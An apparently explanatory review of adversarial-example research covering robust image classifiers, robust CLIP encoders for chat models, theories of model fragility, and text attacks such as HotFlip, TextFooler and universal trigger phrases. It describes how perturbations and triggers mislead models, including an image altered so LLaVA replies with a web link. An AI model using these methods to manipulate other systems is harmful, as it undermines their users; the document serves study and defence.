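Nicholas Carlini, one of the three researchers behind the 2018 study of broken defences, has said that thousands of papers on adversarial examples "got nowhere". According to RobustBench's description, there are more than 3,000 papers, and it is often still unclear which approaches really work. Still, the best scores have risen a great deal.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 robustness record in 2024 with a large network and hundreds of millions of computer-generated training images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). A method called MeanSparse beat that record later the same year and also leads Bunzel's lists for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

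| Pictures and budget | Robust model | Accuracy under attack | Its accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 45.8% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
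| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The 2017 figure comes from PGD and the others from AutoAttack, which is usually harsher, so the table if anything understates the progress.

Wang, Li and colleagues reported the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 11.4 points above the previous record. Their method, AdvXL, trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion captioned web pictures. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with one-step attacks, then trained briefly on full-size pictures with three-step attacks. In a trial on a smaller model, shrinking the pictures cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. The large model also resisted other kinds of perturbation better than earlier models, although its training used only attacks that limit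 the change to each pixel value.

The best results have shown little sign of improving since then. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Some later research aims to train with less compute or to use smaller networks, and accuracy under attack is much lower there. *SORA* (2026), a fast one-step training method, gets a small network to 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on a 100-label version of ImageNet, and 57.3% on unaltered pictures.

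Greater scale alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and fitted their loss with the formula

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the size of the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. On CIFAR-10 that remainder corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that getting there with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their own record model took a little over 10²¹.

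Carlini's remark is therefore too strong if it is about measured accuracy, which rose by almost 30 points on CIFAR-10 in seven years, but it is closer to the truth about security. An attacker with full access to the model still succeeds on about a quarter of the pictures in one of the field's easiest benchmarks, and most of the gains came from scaling up an idea from 2014.

### What people get right

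A fair target for these models is human accuracy on the same altered pictures, which is below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network had misclassified under AutoAttack. The three people averaged about 64% correct, roughly 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming that people would get all the other test pictures right, the researchers estimated human accuracy at 90.5%, close to the ceiling they had predicted with their formula.

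CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels on a side, and changing each pixel value by 8 steps can be enough to make a blurry horse look like another animal. The researchers classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the correct object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. An adversarial example is by definition a picture that people still read correctly, so the invalid pictures shouldn't count. Without them, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, leaving a gap of 17 points.

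The three people all belonged to the research team, so the exact figures are weak evidence. They also looked at pictures computed to fool a network rather than people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that high robust accuracy does not guarantee that a model sorts pictures the way people do.

### Robust encoders for chat models

A more robust vision encoder can protect a whole chat model such as LLaVA. An early attempt, TeCoA, adversarially trained CLIP with the ImageNet labels, which distorted the embeddings of images that didn't fit those labels. The training also constrained only the direction of each embedding, although the language model's projector uses its length too.

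Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided labels altogether. Their method, FARE, starts from the original encoder φ₀ and trains a new one, φ, to make this quantity small for each picture x:

maximum over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + d) − φ₀(x)‖²

The training minimizes the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of an altered picture and the old encoder's embedding of the unaltered one. An attack on the new encoder should therefore barely move the embedding. Unaltered pictures should also keep roughly their old embeddings, so developers can swap the new encoder into an existing chat model without retraining anything else. The training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

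The table gives LLaVA-1.5's results on VQAv2 (a set of questions about photographs) and its average over four tests. Two of those tests grade captions on a scale that can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages.

| Encoder, with its training budget | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 | Average, unaltered | Average, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 1.0 |
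| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

Under attack, FARE takes LLaVA from complete failure to a bit under half of its normal accuracy on VQAv2, but it lowers accuracy by about 6 points when nobody attacks. It does better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues altered a photograph of a busy street so that LLaVA, with the original encoder, answered with a web link. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA still described the street.

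Later work has gone in two directions. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) still adjusts an existing CLIP encoder, which takes relatively little compute, but guides the training with better text than TeCoA's bare class names. Delta2-LLaVA, also from 2025, used far more compute. Its developers trained the encoder from the start on adversarial examples made from web pictures, then used adversarial examples again when teaching the chat model to follow instructions. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists Delta2-LLaVA's average on the same four tests under attack as 61.5, compared with 20.1 for LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255.

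McDonald and colleagues also tried to make both kinds of model call a football a cube. The perturbation that fooled ordinary LLaVA looked like noise and left the ball round. To fool Delta2-LLaVA, the attack had to change the ball's shape into something like a box. McDonald and colleagues then gave a reasoning model a FARE-type robust encoder and found that longer reasoning helped it resist altered pictures much more than it had helped the original model.

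## 2014 to 2026: competing explanations of why models fail this way

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations of adversarial examples since 2014, and none is generally accepted. In order of appearance, the proposed causes are networks behaving too much like weighted sums, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, patterns in the data that people don't notice, and the way networks store many concepts in few numbers. Several of these can be true at once, so much of the dispute is about which matters most.

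### Excess linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear, so thousands of tiny changes with well-chosen signs add up. Fawzi (2015) supported part of this with proofs in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. He showed that if the classes in a task are hard enough to distinguish, even an accurate linear classifier can't be robust. He also proved that when inputs have many dimensions, a classifier can resist random noise far better than deliberately chosen changes. But his limits on robustness also applied to quadratic classifiers, which suggests that a model doesn't have to be linear to be fragile.

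Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, object that almost every classifier, including the best possible one, copes better with random noise than with chosen changes. In one of their examples, with d input values, the best classifier withstands random changes of total size about d and chosen changes of about √d. A neural network withstands random changes of about √d and chosen changes of only a small constant size. The linear argument explains why both lose a factor of √d when the changes are chosen, but not why the network is so much worse than the best classifier.

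### Geometry in many dimensions

Other researchers looked for the cause in the geometry of the space of possible images. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial task in which each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres and a classifier must identify which one. They showed that when the spheres have many dimensions, most points lie close to a point that even a very good classifier gets wrong.

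The reason can be seen on a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, one for each value in a colour picture 224 pixels on a side. Any single coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/388 in size, so nearly all of the sphere's surface lies very close to any chosen "equator". If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface, the errors are furthest from everything else when they form a round cap. Even then, the cap begins only 0.006 from the equator, so half of all points are within about 0.006 of an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart.

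*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes later proofs that reached different conclusions under different assumptions about the data. One shows that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data are spread out enough. Another extends this to perfect classifiers if the pictures in each class are spread over the whole range of possible pixel values without bunching too tightly. A third shows that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region.

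Photographs seem closer to that last case, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere theorem a warning about geometry and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. A robust classifier may exist but be hard to find with known training methods. People also read most altered photographs correctly, which suggests that geometry alone doesn't make robustness impossible.

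Most measurements of real networks' boundaries have covered only one or two dimensions at a time. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) uses sets of adversarial directions to measure a boundary's shape in many dimensions at once. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured something different, the variety of pictures that a network confidently gives one label. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it saw, for example, a cat. After doing this many times, they counted the directions in which the resulting pictures varied:

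(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction available to a CIFAR-10 picture. Images that the network classified as cats scored about 3,060, while real photographs of a class scored about 10. Similarly, the larger pictures that CLIP matched strongly to a caption varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions. A caption of random letters scored no lower than "a photo of a bedroom".

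If the region of images a network classifies as cats extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog should be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, as this explanation predicts. But the search started from noise, which already varies in every direction, so the estimate of 3,060 dimensions partly reflects the starting point. Photographs also cover only a narrow part of what people would recognise as a cat, which includes sketches and cartoons.

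Salvatore and colleagues also modelled the cat region as an ellipsoid. As its dimension rose to the maximum, its squared distance from a random point fell from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 still corresponds to a change of about 33/255 per pixel value, four times the usual budget of 8/255. The ellipsoid model therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't explain why real perturbations are so small.

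### The University of Iowa's compression result

The University of Iowa (2026) announced in February that its researchers had found mathematical evidence of why "even the most advanced" AI systems are easy to trick. Its example was an altered image of a panda that a model labelled a bubble. The announcement concerned a paper by Gao and colleagues that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. The paper's central idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), which argued that classifiers are fragile because they compress their input and base their decision on only part of it.

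One theorem in the 2026 paper concerns an artificial task that works like a row of d switches. Each switch has its own random pattern of d numbers, which it adds to the input when on and subtracts when off. The correct label is the setting of the last switch.

1. Flipping the last switch changes the input by twice its pattern, and the length of that pattern grows like √d.
2. The other switches' patterns overlap with it, so most of that change could also have come from them.
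3. A linear network that gives exactly the right output for every combination of switches has to ignore everything the other switches affect. That leaves one direction, in which the last pattern has a length of only about 1.
4. An attacker changes the input along that direction and flips the label. The change needed stays about the same size however large d becomes.

The best possible classifier compares the whole input with every valid combination. The altered input is still very close to the original, so this classifier would still classify it correctly, and fooling it takes a change of about √d. This leads to the paper's main result, that a network can be only 1/√d as robust as the best possible classifier.

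The theory predicted the behaviour of small trained networks quite well. In 18 accurate networks that had 12 inputs and closely matched the theory's assumptions, a successful attack needed on average 36% of the last pattern's length, against a predicted 33%. There is much less evidence from real photographs. Gao and colleagues paired each of four photographs of English springer spaniels with the most similar photograph of an Afghan hound. They treated half the distance between the two pictures as the change needed to fool an ideal classifier. Attacks on Inception-ResNet-v2, an older image classifier, needed 6% to 8% of that change.

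That is a large gap, but 1/√d would be 1/388 for a picture 224 pixels on a side. Half the distance between two photographs is also a loose benchmark, because much of the difference comes from pose and background. The paper says the theory needs to be extended to more kinds of data and networks, and it did not test a chat model. Compression is a plausible cause of fragility, but there is too little evidence here to call it the root cause or to apply this explanation to the most advanced systems.

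### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks learn patterns that really do help to classify photographs, but that a tiny change can reverse. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

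average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst permitted perturbation:

average of [ minimum over permitted d of y · f(x + d) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify images correctly, but small, deliberate changes to an image can make it misleading. It could be a faint arrangement of pixels that is slightly more common in cat photographs than in dog photographs. Ordinary training reinforces any pattern that improves accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over patterns like this.

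To test whether such features exist, the team trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, always turned "dog" into "cat".
3. They added a small perturbation that made the network give the target label. The perturbation's total size was limited to 0.5, or about two steps per pixel value if spread evenly.
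4. They stored the altered photograph under the target label. A person would see a dog filed under "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered pictures alone.
6. They tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on an ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
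| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule version is stronger evidence because every picture labeled "cat" visibly showed a dog. A network that learned from what people can see would label real dogs "cat" and get almost everything wrong. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, but the new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

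In a companion experiment, the team built a training set containing mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on it in the ordinary way, without attacks, was fairly robust. This is also evidence that linearity alone doesn't explain the failures, because changing only the training pictures made the same kind of network much harder to fool.

The explanation also accounts for transfer. If two networks learn the same useful patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that the designs that learned more from the altered pictures were also fooled more often by adversarial examples computed on the original network.

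### Replies to the experiment

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the replications succeeded, including those by two researchers who were sceptical at first. Researchers disagreed mainly about what the results meant.

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh suspected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a simple classifier on the altered pictures, using only features he could prove were robust. With random target labels, it scored 23.5% on unaltered photographs, so these traces explain at least part of that result. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that most of the fixed-rule accuracy plausibly came from non-robust features, as Ilyas and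 colleagues had said.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fooled one network while ten similar networks gave the correct answer. They succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network they were made for but 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one, where ordinary PGD perturbations succeeded 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of unaltered photographs correctly. These perturbations exploited quirks of a single network and contained nothing useful about real pictures.

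His replication with ordinary PGD at 8/255 also qualifies the original result. The new network labeled 23.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, but it gave 40.4% the wrong label that had accompanied similar-looking pictures in training. Under these conditions, the network learned something from the perturbations but more from the visible content of the images.

Nakkiran also designed a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight noise, and some of the training labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and resist changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, misread almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. A network whose training was stopped early was robust, so the cause was overfitting.

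Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify photographs correctly from a training set made up entirely of unaltered, mislabelled pictures. If a network's mistakes follow a pattern, such as labelling green pictures "frog", its wrong labels carry information about what it has learned. Adversarial perturbations are therefore only one way to pass such information to a new network.

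Ilyas and his co-authors accepted much of this. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They claim that fixing a network's bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as useful non-robust features remain. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful, which strengthens the proposed link between transfer and shared features.

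Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) posed a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness in networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture, while robust features stay useful. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that networks trained without labels on pictures containing only robust features still had little defence against AutoAttack, so removing non-robust features from the data may not be enough to make a network robust.

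*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which don't. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies photographs, unaltered by any attacker, that robust models classify better than ordinary models do. It attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary models.

### Features that share the same directions

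The most recent explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. Many researchers think that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal list of numbers, and that the list points further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more than 512 concepts in that list by letting their directions overlap, which works because only a few concepts are usually present at once.

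If vᵢ is the direction for concept i and aᵢ is how strongly the input activates it, the network's reading for concept j is

aⱼ + sum over all other i of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The second part is interference. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.05 raises the gibbon reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing in the picture has become more like a gibbon. Ordinary photographs rarely activate so many of these concepts together, but an attacker can look for a perturbation that does.

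Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features appeared more rarely in the data, the networks packed more of them into the same numbers, which is called superposition, and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the amount of packing.

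Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet18, an image classifier. They tested how accurately a second network could break ResNet18's internal activity down into separate features. The second network was more accurate on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which probably means that those versions had less superposition. In the last layer they examined, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary photographs. These results fit the theory, but they can't show how much of a real network's vulnerability superposition causes.

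Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer internal numbers than classes, PGD found perturbations very close to those the theory predicted. Whether an attack on one network also worked on another depended on how the networks arranged their features. Networks trained on uncorrelated data from different random starting points arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data was strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

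Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and compared the theory's predictions of how an attack would affect other labels with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two numbers, but fell to 0.16 when it had ten, one for each label, although the measured attacks still succeeded. Much of the wider network's vulnerability must therefore come from superposition in earlier layers, which the test didn't measure, or from something else. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but that they haven't shown it to be necessary.

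Superposition and non-robust features may be two descriptions of the same problem. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on whether the network stores it in a direction that overlaps with others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two explanations by proposing that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they raise the loss under attack and interfere with other features. A decisive test would be to change the amount of superposition in a large image model without changing its training images, then measure whether its robustness changes.

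### Texture and shape

Models also rely on different cues than people do when nobody is attacking them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested both on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

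People can easily see texture, so this preference differs from sensitivity to imperceptible perturbations. It still supports the more general point behind the work on non-robust features. A classifier trained only to be accurate will use whatever cues work on its training pictures, and can reach high accuracy without relying on the cues that people find most important. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings. These networks relied much more on shape, so the preference for texture comes at least partly from the training data. They also classified pictures with many kinds of distortion more accurately.

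### Whether people are immune

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that people still answer correctly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such perturbations affect people too, using 38 participants. They computed the perturbations on ten image classifiers together, after adding a step that imitated the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. Each picture appeared for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted visual processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as cat or dog.

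Participants made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down, so a general loss of picture quality doesn't explain the effect. In another condition, the picture belonged to neither of the classes participants could choose, and the perturbation still influenced their choice.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time pressure because very short exposures might reveal only a weakness of hurried vision. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed nothing like a cat. If the perturbations had no influence, people should have picked each version half the time. They picked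 the version altered towards "cat" reliably more often than that, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly much more often than chance would predict. This evidence is less direct, because guessing what a machine would say is different from seeing the object oneself.

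Some of the patterns that fool networks therefore also affect human vision, but the effect is much weaker. People show a small preference between two nearly identical photographs, while a network can confidently label a panda a gibbon. The comparison is also unequal. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so people have been tested only on perturbations transferred from artificial networks. Nobody knows how they would do against an attack computed on their own visual system.

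### What the errors imply about machine perception

A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether a picture resembles the images it was trained on. Salvatore and colleagues' networks were more than 90% confident in their labels for images that had started as random noise, many of which still looked like noise to people.

The networks still learn something real about how cats and dogs look, even though a change of a few steps per pixel can make them confuse the two. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, a network learned to recognise real photographs by training on perturbations computed from another network's internal patterns, which could not have happened if those patterns had been arbitrary. Stevinson and colleagues found that classifiers trained from different random starting points arranged their labels in similar ways, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes.

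## 2017 to 2023: text that changes the answer, from reading tests to simple sums

An attack that swaps letters or words has many swaps to choose from. A 200-character news item, in an alphabet of 70 characters, allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single-character swaps and about 95 million pairs of swaps. Researchers found two ways to avoid trying them all, one using the model's gradient and the other using only its outputs.

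All the models attacked in this section date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have long since replaced them. The scores reported here therefore don't show how often current models fail.

### Searching for a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank swaps. Their classifier received each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position showed which letter it was. The gradient then has an entry for every letter at every position, including letters that aren't in the text. Replacing letter a with letter b should change the loss by roughly

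g(b) − g(a)

where g is the gradient entry for that letter at that position. Suppose that for the last letter of "mood" the entry is 0.2 for d, 0.3 for t and 1.1 for P. Changing d to t should then raise the loss by about 0.1, and changing it to P by about 0.9. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank all 13,800 swaps. In a real case, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier move an item about Soweto from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

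The ranking is only an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and a swap is a large one. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and follows several promising combinations of swaps at once. By changing at most 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on over 90% of the news items. People classified the altered items almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% compared with 87.5%).

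TextFooler, a black-box attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, works in three steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Starting with the most influential word, collect up to 50 synonyms, and drop those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence too much by an automatic measure of similarity.
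3. If a synonym changes the label, stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

On film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model of the time, from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed about 6% of the words and needed an average of 1,134 queries per review. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones. It succeeded on 97% of film reviews. In one review, the attack changed the description of the acting from "terrible" to "horrific" and replaced a few other words, and the model then classified the review as positive.

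### Checking that the correct answer has not changed

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the labels matched the original. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asking people to rate whether the changes had preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28. For example, TextFooler had changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

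Both results can be true, since a review can stop making sense and still be recognisably negative. But a reader could fairly take "sappy motorbike" as less favourable than the original, in which case the model is not wrong to change its label. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity limits to match what people accept, and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used methods produce many replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. The human raters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also generally disagreed that the new words kept the meaning. Much of the success reported in 2018 and 2019 therefore probably came from bad synonyms.

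Ebrahimi and colleagues had found the same trade-off. When they allowed only word swaps that met strict conditions on similarity and grammar, they could create just 41 adversarial examples, about 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

### Distracting sentences in reading tests

Adding text is easier to check than replacing it, because the original stays unchanged. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added sentences to paragraphs from SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions by picking a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

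They generated such sentences mostly by program. It changed the key words of the question ("Super Bowl" to "Champ Bowl"), invented an answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar, and others threw out any sentence that was ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer. The attack tried up to five approved sentences on each model and counted the worst result. Across sixteen published models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. (The score, called F1, measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.)

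People's scores also fell on the altered paragraphs, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of the drop came from counting the worst of up to five attempts, which gave people more chances to slip. With one randomly chosen added sentence per paragraph, people scored 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the cases in which one model had failed and found only one where the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question.

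Unlike an image classifier that changes its answer about a panda because of an irrelevant difference, these reading models missed a difference that mattered, the one between the Super Bowl and an invented Champ Bowl. Jia and Liang called this "overstability". When the four models they studied most closely failed, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, which suggests that most human errors had nothing to do with the attack.

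Training on altered paragraphs raised one model's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers, the score dropped to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few familiar fake names.

### Empty phrases and universal triggers

The added text doesn't have to resemble an answer. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, first measured which words of a question a model relied on. If x is the question in numerical form and x′ is an empty question, the contribution of input i is

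(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i on the way from x′ to x

Neural Programmer, a model that answers questions about tables, relied heavily on words like "not" and "at", and much less on nouns. Researchers built phrases out of such words and attached them to the questions. Adding "in not a lot of words" at the end cut accuracy from 33.5% to 10.0%. When they tried each of four phrases at the beginning and at the end, the model got every version right for 3.3% of the questions.

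Trying many versions lowers the score of any unstable model, so the attack phrases need to be compared with harmless ones. "Please answer" and "do you know", built from words the model mostly ignored, together cut accuracy to 27.1%. Two of the attack phrases together cut it to 5.6%. The gap shows that the choice of words caused most of the drop, though the model had been wrong on two thirds of the questions before the attack. Three phrases cut the accuracy of another model, which answers questions about photographs, from 61.1% to 19%. This model kept over half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from every question. It also answered "very" both when asked how symmetrical some white bricks were and when asked how "spherical" they were.

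Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) automated the search in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for one short trigger that would work on every input in a dataset, by making this quantity small:

average over inputs q of L(t, f(s + q))

where s is the trigger, t the target answer and L the loss. The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the". For each position it ranks every word in the vocabulary with a gradient estimate like HotFlip's, computed on a batch of inputs together, and then tests the best candidates by running the model.

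For film reviews, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". When these three words were placed before positive reviews, a model's accuracy on them fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. Triggers could also force a chosen answer in the SQuAD reading test. One made a model answer "new york" to 46.7% of questions beginning with "where". The attack needs the gradient only during the search. After that, anyone can paste the trigger into a text, and many triggers also worked on models with a different design.

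Adding a single word could make a model fail at judging whether one sentence follows from another. When Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model's accuracy on pairs where it did follow fell from 89.5% to 0.03%. "Championship" is a stronger example because, unlike "nobody", it doesn't change what a sentence means, and it cut accuracy to 0.83%. The researchers traced these failures to the training data, in which some words occur mostly in sentences with one particular label. This link between words and labels resembles the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs the same year. The same explanation fit the reading-test triggers less well, since words that often appear next to answers made poor triggers by themselves.

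### Irrelevant facts in school maths

By 2023 language models could solve school problems that take several steps of arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 such problems and made many versions of each, adding one irrelevant sentence to each version. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The researchers added that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer.

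The team wrote templates for the sentences and checked by hand that none of them changed the answer. They varied the topic, the names and the size of the numbers, and tested 4,000 of the resulting problems, mainly on OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The last column of the table counts an original problem only if the model solved every tested version of it.

| How the model worked | Original problems solved | Altered problems solved | Original problems solved in every altered version |
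|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Step by step, majority of 20 answers | 96% | 88.1% | 30% |
| Splitting the problem into smaller questions | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Splitting the problem, majority of 20 answers | 99% | 93.4% | 45% |

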